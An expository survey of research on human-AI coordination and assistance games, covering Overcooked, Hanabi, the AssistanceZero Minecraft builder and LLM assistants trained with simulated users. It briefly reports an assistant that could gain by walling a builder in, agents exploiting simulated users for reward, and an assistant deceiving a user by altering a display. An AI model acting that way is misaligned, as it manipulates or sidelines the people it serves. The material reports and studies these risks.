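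The experiments used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup for a shared reward of 20. Both know the recipe, so there is no hidden goal, and the difficulty is in dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. The researchers built five kitchens and collected 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each. They split the games in two and trained one clone on each half. One clone served as the training partner, and the other stood in for a person in the tests.

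The clones were crude. Some got stuck walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made them take a random action after three time steps in the same place. In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent clone from the start learned to let the clone do all the work. The researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy with the clone.

The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the test clone. Agents trained with the other clone did much better with the test clone, although they had never trained with it. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited there while their partner filled the other, whereas the agents trained with a clone learned to use both.

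The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained against a clone scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Their average advantage across the kitchens was statistically significant over both ordinary self-play (p = 0.01) and a small population of agents that had trained together (p < 0.01).

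The advantage over ordinary self-play is somewhat fragile. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, noting that many players mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). It was also smaller with people than with the test clone, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

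### Does the training partner have to be human-like?

Carroll and colleagues noted that their results might have come from more varied training rather than from the clone's resemblance to people. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes an agent to more situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, but later experiments gave it some support.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights. They saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training to get partners with different habits and levels of skill. They trained a new agent as a best response to the whole collection, a method they call fictitious co-play. In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than one trained with a model that imitates humans,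 and people preferred it as a partner.

The agent trained with partners of varied skill outscored the agent trained with a human clone, even when the test partner was also a clone. Its score depended heavily on that variety. With the test clone it made 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 when the researchers left half-trained and untrained partners out of its training. The clone-trained agent had learned with a weak model of human play, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of the data to build the training clone. It still clearly outscored the self-play agent when each was paired with the test clone, as in the earlier study.

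Fictitious co-play still computes a best response to a fixed model of the partner. The model is a mixture of artificial players, and the designer hopes it is broad enough to include one who plays like a person.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a population of self-play agents on randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that population. They tested the new agent with 73 people in two of the original kitchens, which it had not seen in training. It scored higher than fictitious co-play and four other methods that also used no human data. The study did not include an agent trained against a clone, so it shows how well an agent can do with variety alone, but not whether a good human model would do better.

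### The same comparison in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a hint can mean something different to each group of players, so an agent has to know the conventions its partners use. Dizdarević and colleagues tested agents with their improved clones, which stood in for people. They restricted most of the agents that needed human data to a published sample of 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. The average scores out of 25 were:

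| How the agent trained | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Against a clone of the sample | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | – |
| Against a clone of all the games | 22.59 | 18.80 |

Training against a clone was better than self-play here too. With two players, it was also much better than fictitious co-play, the reverse of the result in Overcooked. A population of self-play agents may include many levels of skill but not the particular conventions that people use.

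Off-belief learning, which uses no human data and discourages agents from developing private conventions, did even better than a clone trained on the small sample. But the score of the agent trained against a clone rose from 19.41 to 22.59 when the clone was trained on all 101,096 two-player games. This last comparison favors cloning because the test partners came from the same games.

More generally, tests with simulated people may not show how well an agent works with real ones. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the Overcooked clones with the original players by how much of the cooking and serving each did, and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human behavior. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with several types of agent, and scores were generally lower than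 when agents played with each other.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested a better human model with real Hanabi players. They used piKL with several values of λ to simulate people of different skill. Their original clone averaged 19.72 points when playing with itself, while the piKL models averaged from 21.81 to 22.66 as λ fell from 10 to 1. They then trained an agent against these models, and it outperformed an agent trained against an ordinary clone when paired with expert humans. This result can't be attributed to the better human model alone, because they also kept the agent's own play close to human habits and let it search ahead during the game.

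## Training assistants against a learned human model

Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model to simulate a builder that worked at roughly human speed. To get a useful assistant, they still had to find a policy that responded well to this builder in an assistance POMDP far larger than those of the door game or the kitchen.

### The building game

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At every time step, the builder and the assistant can each do nothing, move, place a block or break one. There are over 20,000 possible actions, mainly because placing a block means choosing both a position and a type. An episode ends when the house is finished or after 1,500 steps.

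The world state consists of the blocks and the players' positions. A correct block placement or removal earns a reward of 1 because it reduces the number of placements and removals still needed to finish the house by 1, and an incorrect one earns −1 because it increases that number by 1.

The plans come from houses that people made in Minecraft when asked to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept some plans out of training to use for testing. Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the plan. An assistant can dig out a foundation once it has seen the builder mark the outline, but it needs to know much more about the plan to add the final decorations.

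With about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, neither an exact belief nor QMDP is feasible, so a neural network has to learn a shortcut.

### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train one of the simulated builders, plays many episodes and makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The builder trained with PPO built houses easily when it could see the plan. When Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO to train an assistant for a cloned builder and hid the plan from the assistant, the assistant contributed 0% of the house.

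If a block has probability p of being correct, its expected immediate reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 50%. An untrained assistant chooses positions and block types almost at random, so it is nearly always wrong. The clearest signal early in training is that placing and breaking blocks loses reward, while doing nothing does not. The assistant therefore stops building before it has learned to predict the house, and after that it rarely gets the experience it needs to learn when building increases reward.

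The reward is also very noisy. It includes the builder's blocks, which the assistant influences only indirectly, and over a long episode these can obscure the effect of any single action by the assistant. Even a sensible guess can lower the reward, since a block with an 80% chance of being correct still loses 1 20% of the time.

The researchers tried more than 20 variants of PPO. The best one had no memory, received an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block, and earned reward only for its own blocks. It built 7% of the house. The worst scored −14%, meaning it left the builder with more to do.

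Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, and that an assistant trained this way no longer solves the assistance game. It may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can take those actions itself. In the building game, it could gain by walling the builder in and placing the remaining blocks alone. Under the shared reward, a correct block is worth 1 whoever places it, so the assistant earns no extra reward just by taking over the builder's work.

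### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which chooses moves by simulating how a game might continue. AlphaZero needs to know what state each move leads to and what reward it brings. In Go the rules settle both, but here the next state depends on the builder and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict them. Its network takes the history of the episode as input and has four outputs:

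| Output | What it gives | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each assistant action | How often the search tried each action |
| Value | The expected discounted reward from now on | The reward that actually followed |
| Goal | A probability for each block type at each position | The true house plan |
| Human action | A probability for each action the builder might take next | The action the human model took |

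The goal output replaces the belief over 10⁴⁰⁰ plans with 11,000 numbers, ten for each of the 1,100 positions. This loses the correlations between positions. If a wall is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the output gives 50% to each material at every position but can't represent that the blocks will match. But the reward for placing a block depends on only one position, so these numbers are enough to calculate it. Once the builder places the first stone block, the network can revise its predictions for the rest of the wall.

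To choose an action, the assistant runs a tree search. Each simulation has five steps:

1. Starting from the current history h, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest score, Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the action's average result so far, π is the policy output, N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c is a constant. The second term is the same kind of bonus as in piKL, with π in place of the clone.
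2. It draws the builder's action from the human-action output.
3. It works out the new state, adds it and both actions to the history, and uses the goal output to estimate the reward. If stone has a 90% probability at some position, placing stone there is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not visited before. The value output then estimates the reward from that point on.
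5. It adds up the rewards along the path and updates the average for every action on it.

The assistant runs 100 search simulations before each action in training, and 20 in the tests. It then chooses an action at random, weighted strongly toward those the search tried most often.

The builder's simulated actions become part of the history, so the goal output changes as the search looks ahead. This gives waiting a realistic value, whereas QMDP would value waiting as if it revealed the whole plan. Suppose the next block is equally likely to be wood or stone, so placing either is worth 0. If the builder's next action would raise the probability of one material to 90%, waiting a step and placing that material is worth 0.8, or 0.76 with the researchers' discount factor of 0.95.

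In each round of training, the program runs 256 games at once for 64 steps each, stores what happened, and adjusts the network. It does this 500 times, for a total of about 8.2 million steps, or about 5,500 full-length episodes. The program drew the house plans, so it can use them as the correct answers for the goal output, although the assistant never sees them while playing. The researchers had recorded 18 episodes with people, so they could hardly have trained the assistant with live builders.

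The goal output tended to overfit to the most recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the predictions the network had made when the program collected the data. In a smaller set of tests, removing this penalty reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25% to 18%. Removing the network's memory reduced the share to about zero, as one would expect in a POMDP.

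### Results with simulated builders

The researchers first tested each assistant with the cloned builder it had trained with, on 1,000 episodes with new houses:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's placements and removals | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

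The builder took 21% fewer actions with AssistanceZero and still completed more of the house. Turning off the search during the test made no difference, because the policy output had already learned to choose the kind of actions the search would find. AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO therefore comes from how it trains, and it doesn't need more computing time for each decision.

To compare AssistanceZero with other ways of making an assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues switched to the piKL builder and trained a new AssistanceZero assistant with it. They also trained two assistants by imitation. The first learned to predict the builder's next action without seeing the plan, and acted only when it was confident, much like autocomplete for code. The second started from the first and learned to imitate an experienced player who had helped people build.

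The piKL builder needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the first imitator, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero. The second imitator was at a disadvantage because it had only nine recorded episodes of one helper to learn from. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it, but more recordings might have helped more. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an assistant's responses, arguing that a person could hardly judge a single action in this game, such as a step to the left.

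### The study with people

Sixteen people then built houses in Minecraft itself. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with the AssistanceZero assistant trained on the piKL builder, and with an expert human player who could not see the plan. People get faster at a house they have built before, so Laidlaw and colleagues balanced the order of the four conditions across participants. Participants were not told which assistant they were working with.

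On a five-point scale, participants gave the AssistanceZero assistant an average helpfulness rating of 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side of these averages and do not overlap. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

They were especially impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high. When the builder broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others, though nobody had programmed it to do so. A builder is unlikely to break a block that belongs in the house, so one removal is strong evidence about how high the wall should be.

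The study had only sixteen participants, and its conditions were favorable. Each participant was assigned a house, displayed as a transparent blueprint, so nobody changed their mind or had only a vague idea of what to build. Still, the assistant was useful to them even though it had trained entirely with a simulated builder derived from five other people. Earlier assistants of this kind had chosen among about 20 goals at most.

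### Conversations as assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language-model assistants in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far the state. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, and a second language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats, would play a user who has that task. A third model would be given the description and judge whether the assistant had accomplished the task. An assistant trained over whole conversations would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less from fooling the simulated user, because the judge would have the real task description.

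Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used a very similar design to train an assistant in *CollabLLM*. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. In the writing task, its prompt contains a finished article that represents what the user wants, along with instructions to make vague requests at first, state preferences and occasionally make mistakes. The assistant, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, sees only the messages.

For each response the assistant might give, the program simulates three continuations of the conversation, each up to two further turns long, and averages their scores. A score combines success at the task, a penalty for making the user read too much, and another model's rating of how engaging the assistant was. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Clarifying questions can score well, even though they accomplish nothing by themselves, because the simulated user answers them and the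 assistant can use the answers.

Wu and colleagues compared the trained assistant with the original model and with the same model under instructions to ask questions:

| Task | Original model | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (similarity to the target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

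Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better of the two baselines, though the absolute gains are only two to four points. The assistant also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, but also in 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

People nevertheless preferred the trained assistant. In a study, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

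### Does the simulated user have to be realistic?

That study used a single simulated user, so it can't show how much the choice of user matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) varied the simulated user and kept everything else the same. In one condition, a language model was prompted to play a user with a given aim. In another, the same model had been fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A separate copy of a small assistant trained with each simulated user.

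The researchers tested the assistants with both simulated users, scoring conversations from 0 to 100. They also asked 283 people to write something with two assistants side by side and choose the better response at each turn:

| Assistant's training partner | Score with role-played user | Score with fine-tuned user | Win rate with people against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
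| Role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. They had a modest but clear preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the role-played user resembles the self-play agents in Overcooked, which did very well only when paired with copies of themselves.

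Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-played user by starting from real opening messages and adding personalities, such as an impatient user. This produced better assistants on a benchmark of real requests, but they still performed worse than the one trained with the fine-tuned user. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned model did. The fine-tuned user's advantage was greatest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It made no significant difference in mathematics and programming, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

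These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose assistant also trained with a role-played user but did help people. The studies used different assistants, and Wu and colleagues explicitly rewarded engagement and brevity. Perhaps a well-chosen reward can make up for a crude user model, but neither study tested this.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

Role-played users tend to be easier to help than real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, and 31 simulated users then did the same tasks. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

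The simulated customers gave more information at once than people did. 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulated customers were also more polite and less likely to complain. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Instructions based on these findings made one simulated user more human in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

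More capable models do not automatically solve the problem. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulated users with real ones in 5,000 programming and 5,000 writing conversations. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread over the groups. A score of zero would mean identical distributions:

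| User | Programming | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Of the general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were the closest to real users, but in writing they were still more than 20 times as far from them as the second sample was. In the Llama family, a model with 8 billion parameters was closer to real users than one with 70 billion.

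UserLM-8b, a small model from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), learned from real users' messages and came closest in writing, though Mehri and colleagues caution that its training data overlap with their test. It did badly in the customer-service tasks, with a similarity score of 62.0, and sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to a limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions. Fine-tuning on real chats can therefore make a simulated user more realistic in ordinary conversation but less reliable when it has to pursue an assigned goal.

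The realism a simulated user needs depends on its purpose. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Training requires more realism, because the assistant keeps changing to exploit whatever the simulated user rewards. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". Its agents trained with a language model that played the user either almost deterministically or with more random variation. The agent trained with the predictable user kept earning high rewards in training while its performance with other simulated users got worse. Training with the more varied user largely prevented this.

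*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user on human conversations, then on 13 realistic patterns of behavior to add variety. Agents trained with a frozen copy of this simulated user outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulated users. This shows that the agents' skills transfer between models of users, but the test did not include people, so it is weaker evidence than the preferences in Suh and colleagues' study.

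### Whose judgment supplies the reward

A simulated user can also rate the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains one that privately scores every response from 1 to 5 before it writes its next message. Using these scores as the reward took less than half the computation of using a separate judge. The resulting assistant met 41.4% of the requirements on a benchmark of real requests, up from 28.8% before training. But an assistant trained with an ordinary role-played user and a judge reached 39.8%, so the more realistic user added little on this benchmark. The researchers did not test the assistants with people.

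This design changes the assistant's objective. Naous and colleagues restrict the private assessments to things a user could notice. In a programming task, a bug that the user overlooks would lower the score no more than it would lower a real user's opinion. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal, the bug would count, because the judge or the hidden tests check the work against the goal itself.

Automatic checks of whether the agent reached the goal also make errors. When Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded, they said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures. They said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes.

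## What is lost when the human is not expected to coordinate

The Boltzmann and piKL models describe a person who plans as if working alone. An assistant trained with such a model learns from what the person does but does not expect the person to do anything for its benefit, as a cook might by putting the most distinctive ingredient on the counter first just to show a helper what the dish is.

The solitary model does not account for people choosing an action partly to inform the assistant, or for the assistant interpreting the action on the assumption that they did. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calls such a person pedagogic and such an assistant pragmatic. A literal assistant reads every action as ordinary work on the task.

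In one example, a cook wants soup, but the assistant initially believes the dish is salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The salad also needs spinach, and the soup requires the assistant to purée the tomatoes. On the second turn, the cook does nothing. A pragmatic assistant infers that a cook who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal assistant sees the same actions but fails to infer the right dish, so the soup never gets made.

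People act differently when they want to be understood. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 60 online participants move through a grid to one of three goals. Some participants earned money for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route was less ambiguous than the other. Participants showing the goal to a partner took the less ambiguous route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the rest.

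In a second experiment, some colored tiles were safe and others carried a penalty. Participants who were showing the task took detours over safe tiles and went back over them, yet they earned as many points as those who were only doing it. Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. It learned the rewards more accurately from the paths of participants who were showing the task than from the other paths. A learner that doesn't expect people to signal can therefore still benefit when they do, although these participants were instructed and paid to signal.

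### Teaching an assistant that takes actions literally

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when an assistant assumes a person will simply do the task well, doing so is not always the person's best response. In their example, a person and an assistant make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 and only the person knows it. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

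Someone who ignores the assistant makes two of the more valuable item, and one of each only if the values are exactly equal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an expert demonstration. The assistant's best response is to make 90 of whatever the person made two of, and 50 of each if the person made one of each. With this assistant, the person's choices lead to the following totals:

- Two paperclips: 2θ + 90θ = 92θ.
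- Two staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ).
- One of each: 1 + 50 = 51.

Making one of each is best when 92θ and 92(1 − θ) are both below 51, that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). If θ is 0.49, an expert makes two staples and the total is 46.92. Making one of each instead lowers the reward from the person's own turn by 0.02 but raises the total to 51.

The theorem is that in some games, when the assistant plays its best response to an expert, the person can do better by no longer acting like one. The average gain in this example is small because only 11% of the possible values of θ fall in the interval. The expected total rises from 69 to about 69.27.

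Teaching could help more in a simulated navigation task. The demonstrator starts in the middle of a grid and moves through it while the assistant watches. The assistant then starts from a random cell and has to collect reward. Each cell's reward depends on how close it is to each of 3 or 10 known points. Each point has a weight between −1 and 1 that only the demonstrator knows.

The researchers compared two simulated demonstrators. The expert collects as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstrator chooses the path τ that maximizes

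φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each point, and φ_θ is the average φ the assistant would expect from someone with the weights θ. The first term is the reward along the path, and the second is a penalty for differing from what the assistant expects, with its size set by η. On a map with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the assistant learned little about the other, while the instructive demonstrator visited both.

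Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both demonstrators on 500 random sets of weights. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and, on two other measures, more accurate estimates of the reward (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for all three). The advantage in accuracy was larger with 3 points than with 10, which the researchers take as a sign that fewer weights are easier to teach. These statistics show that the difference was very consistent, but they don't measure its size. The instructive demonstrator was a program designed around the assistant's learning method, and real people rarely know in such detail how an assistant learns.

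### The inference ceiling

In both of these examples, a person who teaches well can make up for an assistant that reads actions literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a situation in which no action the person could choose is enough. This can happen when every good action for one goal is also good for another.

Suppose the assistant assigns probability b to goal θ and 1 − b to goal θ′. For someone working alone, k actions tie for best under θ. All k are also among the m best actions under θ′, so m is at least k. The person takes one of the k actions.

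Now let the assumed rationality β grow without limit. The modeled person then chooses evenly among the best actions, so the observed action has a probability of 1/k under θ and 1/m under θ′. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's new belief in θ is

(b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

This is less than 1 unless the assistant was already certain. If k and m are equal, the assistant's belief stays at b. If m is twice k, the odds in favor of θ double. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling.

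Assuming a less rational person doesn't make certainty possible either. With n actions available, a Boltzmann-rational person takes any given best action with probability at least 1/n, whatever β is. The observed action therefore has a nonzero probability under θ′, and the assistant can never rule θ′ out.

With more than two goals, each goal for which the observed action is a best action gets a weight equal to its prior probability divided by its number of best actions. Suppose three goals are equally likely, and the observed action is the only best action for the first goal, one of two for the second, and one of three for the third. The weights are in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3, so the first goal has the highest probability, but only 6/11, or about 55%.

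### A shape the person cannot get

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate the ceiling with a task in which a person and an assistant build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The person adds a block, and then the assistant adds the last one. Each can place a block at the side or on top. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1, which gives these shared rewards:

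| Person, then assistant | If the goal is the low shape | If the goal is the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

A person working alone who wants the low shape has one good move, the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place the two blocks in either order, so both moves are equally good. With k = 1 and m = 2, a block at the side raises the assistant's belief in the low shape from b to at most

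2b / (1 + b).

Once there is a block at the side, the assistant should add another there if it thinks the low shape is more likely than not, and otherwise put its block on top. The ceiling on its belief in the low shape reaches one half only when its starting belief, b, is 1/3. If b is lower, the assistant will never build the low shape.

When b = 0.2, a person who wants the low shape gets the tall one whether they place their block at the side or on top. Placing it at the side raises the assistant's belief in the low shape to 0.33, but the tall shape is still twice as likely, so the assistant puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Placing it on top makes the assistant certain of the tall shape, so it adds the block at the side.

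Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assistant incorrigible in the short term because the person has no move that would correct it. The assistant's reasoning is still correct. If people choose as the model says, 80% of them want the tall shape and half of those start at the side, so building the tall shape is the right response to a side block.

### How much reward the solitary model loses

The payoff table is small enough that we can calculate the loss exactly. Let b be the probability of the low shape, and suppose the person chooses as the solitary model predicts.

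If b is below 1/3, the assistant always completes the tall shape. People who want that shape get 2 and the rest get 0, so the expected reward is 2(1 − b).

If b is above 1/3, the assistant always places its block at the side. People who want the low shape get 2. People who want the tall shape get 2 if they placed their own block on top and 0 if they placed it at the side, for an average of 1. The expected reward is therefore 2b + (1 − b) = 1 + b.

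A coordinated pair always earns 2. The person places a block at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall one, and the assistant adds a block at the side. The loss is thus 2b below 1/3 and 1 − b above it:

| Probability of the low shape | Highest belief after a side block | Reward of the best response | Loss compared with the coordinated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
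| 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.80 | 0.20 |

The loss peaks at 2/3, which is a third of what the pair could have earned. It is smaller when one shape is much more common, because the assistant can usually guess right. When b is 0.1, the average loss is only 0.2, but all of it falls on the 10% of people who want the low shape, who each lose the full 2.

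The cause of the loss also changes at 1/3. Above 1/3, the assistant always adds a block at the side, as it would in the coordinated pair. All the loss comes from people who want the tall shape and start at the side. They could eliminate it on their own by noticing what the assistant does and placing their block on top. Below 1/3, the assistant completes the tall shape whatever people do, so no change in their behavior would help. The assistant would have to interpret a side block differently, as a pragmatic assistant does.

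### Larger tasks and an extreme case

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a cooking task in which the same kind of ambiguity causes failures. A sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. At every step, the cook and the assistant each prepare one unit of something or wait, and they earn a reward only if they make the right dish.

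The assistant starts with meat. A cook who plans alone and wants soup is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients, while one who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread. If the two dishes are equally likely, seeing the cook prepare bread raises the probability of a sandwich only from 50% to 60%. In the coordinated solution, a cook who wants soup prepares tomatoes and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting would waste a turn for a cook working alone, but here the assistant can infer from it which dish to make. Across tasks with different numbers of recipes, the coordinated pair always made the right dish, while an assistant using the best response to a cook who plans alone failed up to half the time.

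Most of this loss seems to come from the cook's behavior. In a test with four recipes, an assistant trained for a solitary cook succeeded 70% of the time with such a cook, but every time with a cook who signaled. The recipes evidently gave the cook enough ways to communicate with a literal assistant, unlike the block task when b is below 1/3.

Fisac and colleagues also compared the two approaches with four recipes, and they varied the cook's rationality:

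| Cook | Solitary cook, literal assistant | Pedagogic cook, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

When the cook acts almost at random, coordination adds little because the cook's signals are unreliable. Coordination makes the most difference at β = 5, probably because Boltzmann-rational people make fewer errors when more depends on the choice. A cook who considers how the assistant will respond sees that an unclear action could spoil the whole meal, while a cook working alone sees little difference between the options.

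These figures come from simulated cooks. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people worked with both kinds of assistant and knew which one was trained to expect teaching. The assistants did about equally well with two to four recipes, but with five, the one trained for a coordinated pair did significantly better. Its advantage across all the tasks was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Many participants said they behaved similarly with both assistants, and one said she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. The sample was tiny and made up mostly of technical people, but the results suggest that some people signal even to an assistant that isn't trained to expect it.

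In the most extreme case, the person's actions are useful only as signals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant has to name the person's goal, and the person's action doesn't affect the reward. A person acting alone has no reason to prefer any action, so the model predicts a random choice that reveals nothing about the goal. With ten equally likely goals, the assistant can only guess, and is right 10% of the time. A coordinated pair is always right with ten signals, and right 90% of the time with nine.

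That comparison exaggerates what a real pair could gain without preparation. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, equally good ways to match ten signals to ten goals. Unless the person and the assistant have agreed on one, they have no reason to expect to choose the same one.

### Getting information by hiding it

So far, the person could see everything in the world. When they can't, a best response to someone who doesn't signal may have another drawback. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a user choosing between two computers in a cluster.

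The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the processor's brand. The assistant doesn't know these preferences but must later choose a computer for the user. If the user first chooses between two computers with ordinary processors, they pick the preferred brand, and the assistant learns nothing about the more important preference.

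The assistant can, however, alter the display so that one of the computers appears to have graphics processors. The user's choice then reveals the important preference. Even though the assistant shares the user's reward function, this deception can be its best response, because it leads to a slightly worse choice now but a much better one later.

There is also an honest solution, in which the user chooses the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics processors" and the second to mean the opposite. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because the user would have to ignore a real preference between the computers and follow an agreed code instead. They prove that such interference is unnecessary if the user and the assistant can send each other messages freely. In practice, messages take time and people can misunderstand them, so some need for interference may remain.

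### When nothing is lost

A literal assistant does as well as a pragmatic one if the person's ordinary behavior already reveals the goal. If the observed action is optimal under only one goal, the inference ceiling is 1, so a literal assistant can also become certain of the goal. In the block task, this happens when a block is on top.

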